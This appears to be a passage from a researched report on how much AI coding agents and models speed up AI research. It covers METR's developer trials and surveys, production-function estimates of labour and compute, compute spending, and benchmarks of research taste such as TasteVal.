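Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the saving at 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so their later estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

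The trial had only sixteen developers, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from about 2% to 40%. METR's announcement, quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one relevant setting, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the tools of 2026. The gap between perceived and actual speed may have lasted longer, because it concerns how people judge their own time.

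Anthropic responded to the trial in its report on the August 2025 survey. METR had linked the slowdown to large, complex projects and to knowledge that developers hadn't written down. Anthropic said its staff tend not to give Claude such work, and may have learned which tasks suit it. That is reasonable, but developers in the trial could still write everything by hand when AI was allowed, so they must sometimes have used AI when it slowed them down. A few people in Anthropic's survey also said they spent much longer on certain kinds of work with Claude, because they had to clean up its code or figure out how it worked.

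If the fourfold figure contained an error of the same size, people would really be about 1.5 times as fast. Producing four times as much in the same time means that each piece of work takes 75% less time, and subtracting 40 percentage points leaves a saving of 35%. There's no good reason to expect exactly the same error with a different model and different people, and a tool that really makes people four times as fast may be harder to misjudge. The calculation only shows how sensitive the fourfold figure is to an error that METR has observed once.

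Anthropic's code records give some independent support for a large gain. Every model Kwa applied to the eightfold rise in merged code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### Why the second trial underestimated the gain

METR repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025. This time, in the raw estimates, developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed developers up and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw estimates.

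The problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, and others joined but held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

A developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest, so all ten would take 15 hours with AI instead of 20. The developer doesn't want to risk having to do the five that AI would speed up by hand, and gives the trial only the other five. METR would then measure no speed-up, even if it randomised those tasks perfectly.

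Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer who runs three agents at once and has three finished tasks after two hours has, by the clock, spent two hours on each. If each task would have taken two hours by hand, the trial records no gain, although the developer has done three times as much. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking at alternatives, such as automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

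In the first trial, people overestimated their gains from AI. The second trial probably understated the gains, and this bias gets worse as the tools improve, because more people refuse to work without them. METR points out that trials may also become more expensive, since doing the work without AI takes ever more extra effort. Surveys have a growing advantage because they can still be run.

### Faster work and more valuable work

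METR tried to design a better survey. Between February and April 2026, it collected answers from 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked one question about speed and three about the value of what people produced.

The two can differ a great deal when AI changes which tasks people take on. In METR's example, someone uses AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and spends a tenth of the working week on it. The other nine tenths go on as before. Measured in pre-AI time, the week now contains

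0.9 + (30 × 0.1) = 3.9 weeks of work

This person can truthfully report working almost four times as fast. But if the website matters little to the project, the week was worth hardly more than an ordinary one. Something like this happens at AI companies. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, and their examples included nice-to-have data dashboards.

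METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys overestimate how much AI helps because they think of all the tasks they do now, including ones they would not otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that its March 2026 survey asked about projects people would have worked on regardless, which should reduce this problem. It is harder to know whether busy people answering on Slack made the distinction.

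In METR's own survey, the median reported gain was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need as a replacement. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because several people have to coordinate, but they weren't clearly higher. Answers to a third question, about the fraction of value that would remain without AI, should have matched answers to the first but did not. Respondents seem to have only a rough sense of the gain.

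Survey respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Although the groups were different and value is not the same as speed, this is almost exactly the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial had expected at about that time. METR measured a slowdown instead.

METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be more realistic because they know about the trial, or they may have overcorrected.

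The survey's sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR would like to repeat the survey inside the large AI companies. It recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because people who decide whether the tools are worth their price may judge the gain better than people who enjoy using them.

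### When everyone works faster and the results still have to wait

Anthropic takes the fourfold figure seriously but puts the effect of Mythos Preview on its overall progress below 2 times, partly because even a perfect measure of one person's output would not measure the whole company's progress. Research also needs compute, so the company estimates that individual gains would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace.

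Anthropic also followed up on claims by several employees, in their first weeks with Mythos Preview, that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that each contribution was real but smaller than the employees had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. That is very useful to the person who would otherwise have written the code, but someone still had to know which approach to try.

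*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

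About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves towards testing and checking.

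Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the time saved. Among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

The inference about bottlenecks is plausible but not certain. The data are again self-reports, from online panels that may overrepresent frequent AI users. A longer list of hypotheses is only a problem if the hypotheses deserve testing. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study had not examined their quality, but suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and a backlog full of safe ideas would hold science back less than its length suggests.

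Usage records are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. Over half of the average scientist's messages were for reading and writing, which do not test hypotheses even if ChatGPT saves time on them.

How much of this applies to AI research depends on the kind of waiting involved. A biologist may have to grow cells or test a protein in an animal, while an AI researcher's experiments run on computers. Codreanu made this distinction to Gamble, saying that computational fields can go from idea to result entirely on computers. The delay from physical experiments therefore applies poorly to AI research, which should gain more from the same tools than biology does.

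But Codreanu added that even computational fields run short of computing power, good data and benchmarks, and have to pay for large simulations. The team testing sparse attention could face a similar problem. AI can write ten variants of the method in an afternoon, and the team can try all ten on small models. If four look promising but the company has chips for only one large run, the other three have to wait in a backlog, much like the scientists' or the one a Forethought interviewee described in March 2024.

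The time spent checking carries over more directly, since a bug behind a surprising result may now be in code that nobody on the team wrote. An employee who correctly reports producing the code four times as fast may still need a week of checking before trusting the result.

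## Models of how code, labour and compute combine

Economists estimate what a gain in one part of a job is worth to the whole with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from given amounts of its inputs. Suppose the two inputs are code and all other research work. The most common formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, is then

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

where *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code and *N* is the amount of other work. Each of the three equals 1 before AI arrives. The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is 0.5, doubling the code multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and doubling it again multiplies output by another 1.41. More code always helps, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as much code as the last.

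The Cobb-Douglas function assumes one particular degree to which code can replace other work. A more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, leaves this open:

*Y* = [β × *C*^ρ + (1 − β) × *N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how people respond when one input gets cheaper. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, the best ratio of code to other work rises by about σ%. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, code and other work are substitutes, like butter and margarine, and below 1 they are complements. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes

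*Y* = min(*C*, *N*)

so that output equals whichever input is scarcer. The inputs are now perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and the gain from faster coding is exactly the one that Amdahl's law predicts.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

In July 2026 Kwa used these formulas to work out the implications of Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code from the 2021–2024 average. The rise gives *C* but not *Y*, so Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time on code before AI and that AI speeds up only coding.

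Under Cobb-Douglas, the best share of time for researchers to spend on code stays at half, however fast coding gets. If coding becomes *g* times faster, output rises by a factor of *g*^β for any division of the day, so the best division doesn't change. The amount of other work therefore stays the same, and an eightfold speedup in coding raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

With other elasticities, researchers would change how they spend their time. Kwa works out how much faster coding must have become in each case to produce eight times as much code.

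| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The answer hardly changes whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because the amount of code is already known. If they are complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to yield eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all day on code, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same total. Code is also more valuable to them in this case, which nearly offsets the smaller speed-up.

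They cancel this closely only by coincidence. The first-order effect of the elasticity vanishes when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If Anthropic's code output reached 20 times the old level, an elasticity of 1 would imply an uplift of 4.5, while an elasticity of 1.5 would imply 5.2.

The table also limits how strongly code and other work can complement each other. They cannot be perfect complements, because code output could then at most double, as under Amdahl's law. An elasticity of 0.3 is mathematically possible, but it requires Anthropic's researchers to spend 3.5% of their time on code. Kwa considers that implausible and takes 0.5 as the lowest reasonable value.

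*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1. It models two kinds of improvement in AI. One gets more work out of each unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and the other shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, the first kind becomes less and less useful unless the second keeps up.

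The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time on code matters more than the elasticity. If the share were 60%, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be about 3.5, and if it were a third, the uplift would be exactly 2.

### What could bring the estimate below two

The calculation so far treats every line of code as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up writing throwaway scripts more than writing the code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa therefore tries a second model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and gives the high-stakes code a much smaller speed-up. In one version, AI speeds up low-stakes coding by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes coding by a factor of only 2.8. For mixes of the two that Kwa considers reasonable, researcher uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

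AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If the ratio at Anthropic is 1.83, a central estimate that Kwa calls sketchy, the company effectively has 4.4 times as much code, not eight times. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

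Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI presumably wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. The argument is reasonable, although people who no longer have time to read the code may also let it grow longer.

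Code that does something new but barely useful is harder to correct for. The formulas already assume that extra code is worth less than the code before it, so only an unusually large amount of such code would distort the result. Kwa also thinks this code has a minimum value. If people sensibly choose to spend an hour on a task that AI makes 25 times faster, the work should be at least 4% as valuable as the same amount of core code they would otherwise have written by hand.

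All these models assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps the research. If some write more code because it is convenient or because coding with AI is fun, the models would overestimate how useful that code is.

Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's trial, thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. In Rush's example, the code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, which leaves roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, so these modest corrections bring the uplift below two. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is around 2.5, partly because AI presumably helps with other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

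The eightfold figure therefore makes a researcher uplift of 1.5 to 3 times plausible. It fits poorly with the idea that coding agents have added almost nothing to research, but it can't show whether the gain is closer to 50% or 200%.

### Adding compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes a rough rule for combining researchers' labour with compute:

speed-up of AI research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

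Labour here means researcher uplift, and compute means experiment compute, each relative to its earlier level. The exponents add to 1 because a company whose staff worked twice as fast with twice the compute should do research twice as fast. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5.

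The rule covers only the two thirds of AI progress that Redwood Research attributes to better algorithms, so doubling *overall* progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labour | Speed-up of AI research at 2.83× labour | Speed-up of all AI progress at 2.83× labour | Labour needed to double AI research | Labour needed to double all AI progress |
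|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 1.2× | 10× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 1.5× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 1.7× | 2.7× | 3.7× |

This range matters more than anything in the argument about lines of code. It also helps explain why Anthropic has set such a high threshold. The company says a fourfold gain would have to become ten times larger to double its progress, which implies an exponent of only about 0.25. Redwood Research finds that hard to believe, and in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, doubling progress would take a gain of about eightfold. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the researcher uplift at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 was about 1.55, which would make overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast.

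Experiment compute is also growing. Kwa assumes that it triples every year, which alone would raise research effort by a factor of 1.6 a year under Greenblatt's rule. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If one company's experiment compute grew at that rate, its research effort would rise by a factor of 1.5 a year. Progress would increase by less than effort if good ideas get harder to find.

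A faster pace matters most if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If research productivity had risen fourfold over that period, as the staff survey suggests at face value, the gain would be about 9% per point.

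Even that estimate is high, because the survey covered people's output rather than the research as a whole. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold gain in labour produces 2.15 times as much research, a gain of just under 5% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, so an average over the past two years may understate the current gain.

### Two estimates of whether labour can replace compute

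Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. This assumption matters a lot here because no one has measured the total output or an equivalent of the eightfold rise in code. If the elasticity were 0.5 with the same starting weights, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.55 times as fast instead of 1.77. Doubling the speed would take 11 times the labour instead of 3.5, and no amount of labour could make research more than 2.2 times as fast.

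Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by using more than 1% more compute per employee, the two are substitutes. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily.

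But perhaps researchers need a certain number of experiments near the scale of the best current models, rather than a certain amount of raw computation. An experiment at the scale of GPT-4 takes vastly more computation than one at the scale of GPT-2, so the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages even as computation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier experiments instead of raw computation, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that labour and compute are nearly perfect complements.

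The first version has better data. But if raw computation were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and it changed it completely.

The second version assumes that every company spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training, in every year. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. They also had only 27 observations, one for each company and year with data.

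Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. The team would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each research team gets. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the gain from doubling both were much larger than the product of the two separate gains, labour and compute would be complements.

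### Where the computing power goes

The evidence on how companies divide their compute is better, at least for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, and about $2 billion on running models for customers. The figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, and include projections for the last three months of the year. Epoch also estimated the cost of training the models OpenAI released, based on the likely size and length of each training run.

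These final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total for research and development. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts to sell shares. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

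OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed that research spending was a third of training spending. This difference alone doesn't invalidate their estimates, because a wrong ratio cancels out of the calculation if it is wrong by the same factor every year. The estimates would be affected if the true ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, but there are no figures showing whether it did.

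Spending also gives a rough idea of the exponents. If a company allocates its money optimally, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. An exponent of a third on labour is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range, and would turn an uplift of 2.83 into only a 1.4-fold speed-up of research. But the wage bill shows what companies pay for more people, and the faster people in Greenblatt's rule could be worth a good deal more.

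### What past discoveries needed

Extra programmers would have been of little use if most advances needed huge experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used the original papers behind 36 techniques to work out how much compute the experiments took. The techniques were all used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half could also have been developed under a separate limit of eight H100s, a common type of AI chip.

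Nine of the 36 discoveries took almost no computation to test. Most of these nine are faster ways to carry out the same mathematics, so researchers don't have to train a model to check that it still works. They may still need many chips for a short time. Coding could well have been the bottleneck for discoveries like these.

Barnett finds that the compute used to discover the other techniques has grown by about 2.5 times a year. If the trends continue, the typical discovery in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still only 1% to 10% of the hardware used to train a frontier model in 2025. Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a technique works at scale. Both presumably take up much of the compute that OpenAI uses outside its final training runs.

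An improvement may take little compute to find even if benefiting from it takes a lot. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing well-known improvements from a small model. Together these improvements were worth less than a factor of 10, and the researchers estimate that untested improvements added less than another factor of 10. At least 99% of the 22,000-fold gain was therefore missing at small scale.

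Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few improvements become more valuable as models grow. The largest was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which most large language models now use. In their experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of several hundred. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computation between model size and training data, reduced the computation needed by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

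The Transformer is also on Barnett's list, and its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips. The Transformer was already better at small scale, so a small experiment could show its advantage. Chinchilla scaling was harder to find. An influential earlier recipe worked about as well as Chinchilla's at the sizes its authors had tested, and did worse only with larger models. More experiments at the original sizes would not have revealed the difference.

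Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean for automated research. In their extreme example,

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute used for training. Better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*, and after that they do nothing until the company has more chips. A vast supply of AI programmers could then discover excellent algorithms that no existing computer is large enough to benefit from.

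They don't think the history proves this, though. Companies have had more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might find other algorithms that work better with the compute they have. Gundlach and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way, since none of their own models had more than 29 million parameters.

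### Why companies don't just hire more programmers

Sholto Douglas's argument that Google could have put more engineers on Gemini applies to the whole industry. Programmers are cheap compared with chips, so companies could hire more of them until writing code no longer held research back.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, not much slower than the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year. The companies apparently valued both staff and chips. A company stops hiring when the next employee is no longer worth the cost, including the time colleagues spend on training and coordination. The point at which it stops is therefore weak evidence of how much it would gain from making its existing staff several times faster.

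Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute but only one week and 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class employees and 50 years' worth of working time.

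They expect NormalCorp to match SlowCorp's results in about a tenth of its year or less. If losing so much speed, talent and staff would slow a company that much, gaining them should speed it up by about as much. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms around 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a small gain from AutomatedCorp has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping.

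Speeding up existing staff is worth more than adding people because larger companies are harder to coordinate. Greenblatt and Lifland roughly account for this by raising the increase in staff to the power 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 people, and to the power 0.3 when it grows from there to 200,000. To match an uplift of 2.83, a company would need about 4.4 times as many people with the first exponent and 32 times as many with the second. A company could therefore be right to turn down another thousand programmers and still gain a lot from AI that speeds up the ones it has.

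Adding more of only one input may help research less than removing it would hurt, because companies choose how much to spend on staff and chips and so should already be near the best balance. For example, a farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but 100 times more water barely helps. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes much difference, partly because companies can't buy staff who think faster at any price. They also note that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and that research kept working across that whole range.

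The last point is weaker than it looks. If researchers need experiments near the scale of the best models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, the relevant quantity is the number of those experiments a company can afford, which may have changed very little while the amount of compute grew rapidly.

Cunningham and colleagues quote more recent evidence from OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute could have run experiments instead, so the increase suggests that OpenAI saw value in more coding. However, the share may have started so low that the company gave up very little.

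### Learning more from each experiment

Better researchers might get more out of a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a number, *x*, for how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, *x* is 1,000, and the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand useful small ones. If AI takes over the research, compute limits progress as much as before unless AI is better than people at this kind of prediction, which would raise *x*.

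The scaling recipe that Chinchilla replaced suggests that more careful analysts might have learned more from the same training runs. Later researchers traced the recipe's error partly to the small size of the models, but also to how its developers had counted parameters and set up the early part of training. Forethought's interviewees disagreed most about how much room for such improvement is left.

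Better code can save compute too. Denain and Wu note that experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because chips sit idle between runs, after crashes and while people debug. Coding agents can shorten these delays and write programs that use the hardware more fully.

However, these savings eventually run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already reaching 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. They also consider a model that depends on two algorithms, whose compute requirements add together. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute, the other still needs as much as before, so progress speeds up and then slows again. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs, where checking requires another training run.

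Automated coding can replace some compute, mostly by reducing waste. To replace much more, AI would also have to choose better experiments and judge which results from small experiments will hold at large scale, which depends on research taste.

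## Tests of research ideas and judgement

Skill at choosing experiments is harder to test than skill at coding them. Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but to test research taste, someone has to establish which choice was better. Experts may disagree about that, or all be wrong. A good idea can also fail because of bad code, so a useful test has to judge the idea separately from the code.

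### AI ideas before and after someone tries them

In an earlier study, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from other researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one of these ideas, either from a person (19 projects) or from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 projects). The researchers didn't know which kind they had. They could change details of the experiments but not the method, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

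| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

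Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current models' ideas. The result about reviewers is less dated. Their scores for the written ideas mostly had little relation to how the projects turned out, and AI ideas that looked more exciting on paper tended to have less exciting results.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements and kept only clear, confident preferences. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%.

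On those pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal experts preferred 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The models probably trail people at this, but the test measures only agreement with experts, and nobody ran the experiments to see who was right.

### Predicting which idea will win

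*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested judgement more objectively, by taking pairs of ideas that a conference paper had compared on several benchmarks, hiding the results and asking which idea had performed better. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing.

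The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs from language research, with five voting on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the fine-tuned system was right on 29. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right only 60% of the time.

Matching the experts on this test is therefore not much of an achievement. But they spent about nine minutes on each pair, and a researcher who has worked on a problem for months may well predict better. The pairs also came from published papers, which leave out most failed ideas. The system's accuracy on a small set of unpublished projects was 63.6%.

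The jump from chance to 77% suggests that models can learn this kind of judgement from a record of past results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, for the same purpose. AI companies' large private records of their own experiments, including the failures, would presumably be better training material than published papers.

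### Months of software and days of research

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Ryan Greenblatt's tests in early 2026 of how large a project AI could complete almost by itself. A program Greenblatt wrote split the work among AI agents. Two of the tasks were software projects that would take people 3 to 30 person-years. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

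They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress on a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well.

Both kinds of task were easy to check. In the software projects, the agents could write tests, fix whatever failed and repeat, so a bad decision rarely did lasting damage. In the research task, however, the agents were poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and judging how much time each deserved. They mostly tried small adjustments and lost a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

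Poor judgement was also the biggest obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects. The agents made bad choices or judged results to be good when they weren't. Greenblatt could often compensate by making them do the project far more thoroughly, though this added a lot of low-value work.

These are one person's estimates, and Greenblatt hasn't said what the large tasks were. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* also suggests that a big software project may be a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, finishing months of that work takes no more judgement than finishing a few weeks of it, while a single hard research problem is more difficult to divide up.

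### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Greenblatt thought then that AI was at least several years from matching the best experts at getting results from expensive compute. By October 2026, P-Zero Research had measured something close to this, at least for small experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding by giving the two jobs to different agents. The AI under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results without suggesting what to do next. The Researcher then plans another experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed. Human experts used the same coding agent, but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

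The eight tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and has to select 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is how well the model predicts good text, averaged over the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but the two languages count equally in the score, so the Researcher has to decide how much to filter each language and how often to repeat the scarce ones.

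The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs / chip time the AI needs to reach the same score

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and compared the AI with the best human attempt at each task. They calculated a multiplier by dividing the time the expert needed to reach a given score by the time the AI needed. If the expert needs 40 hours and the AI needs 20, the multiplier is 2. They also compared final results, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's.

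| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

P-Zero's preliminary results put Opus 5 level with the experts, and the published interval is consistent with that. Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of them and costs about a thirtieth as much, at $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that. So Greenblatt's trials, which date from the time of Opus 4.6, probably understate what current models can do.

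Opus 5.5 reaches the expert's result in less than half the chip time, but then improves on it only slightly. The final results have doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than the multiplier.

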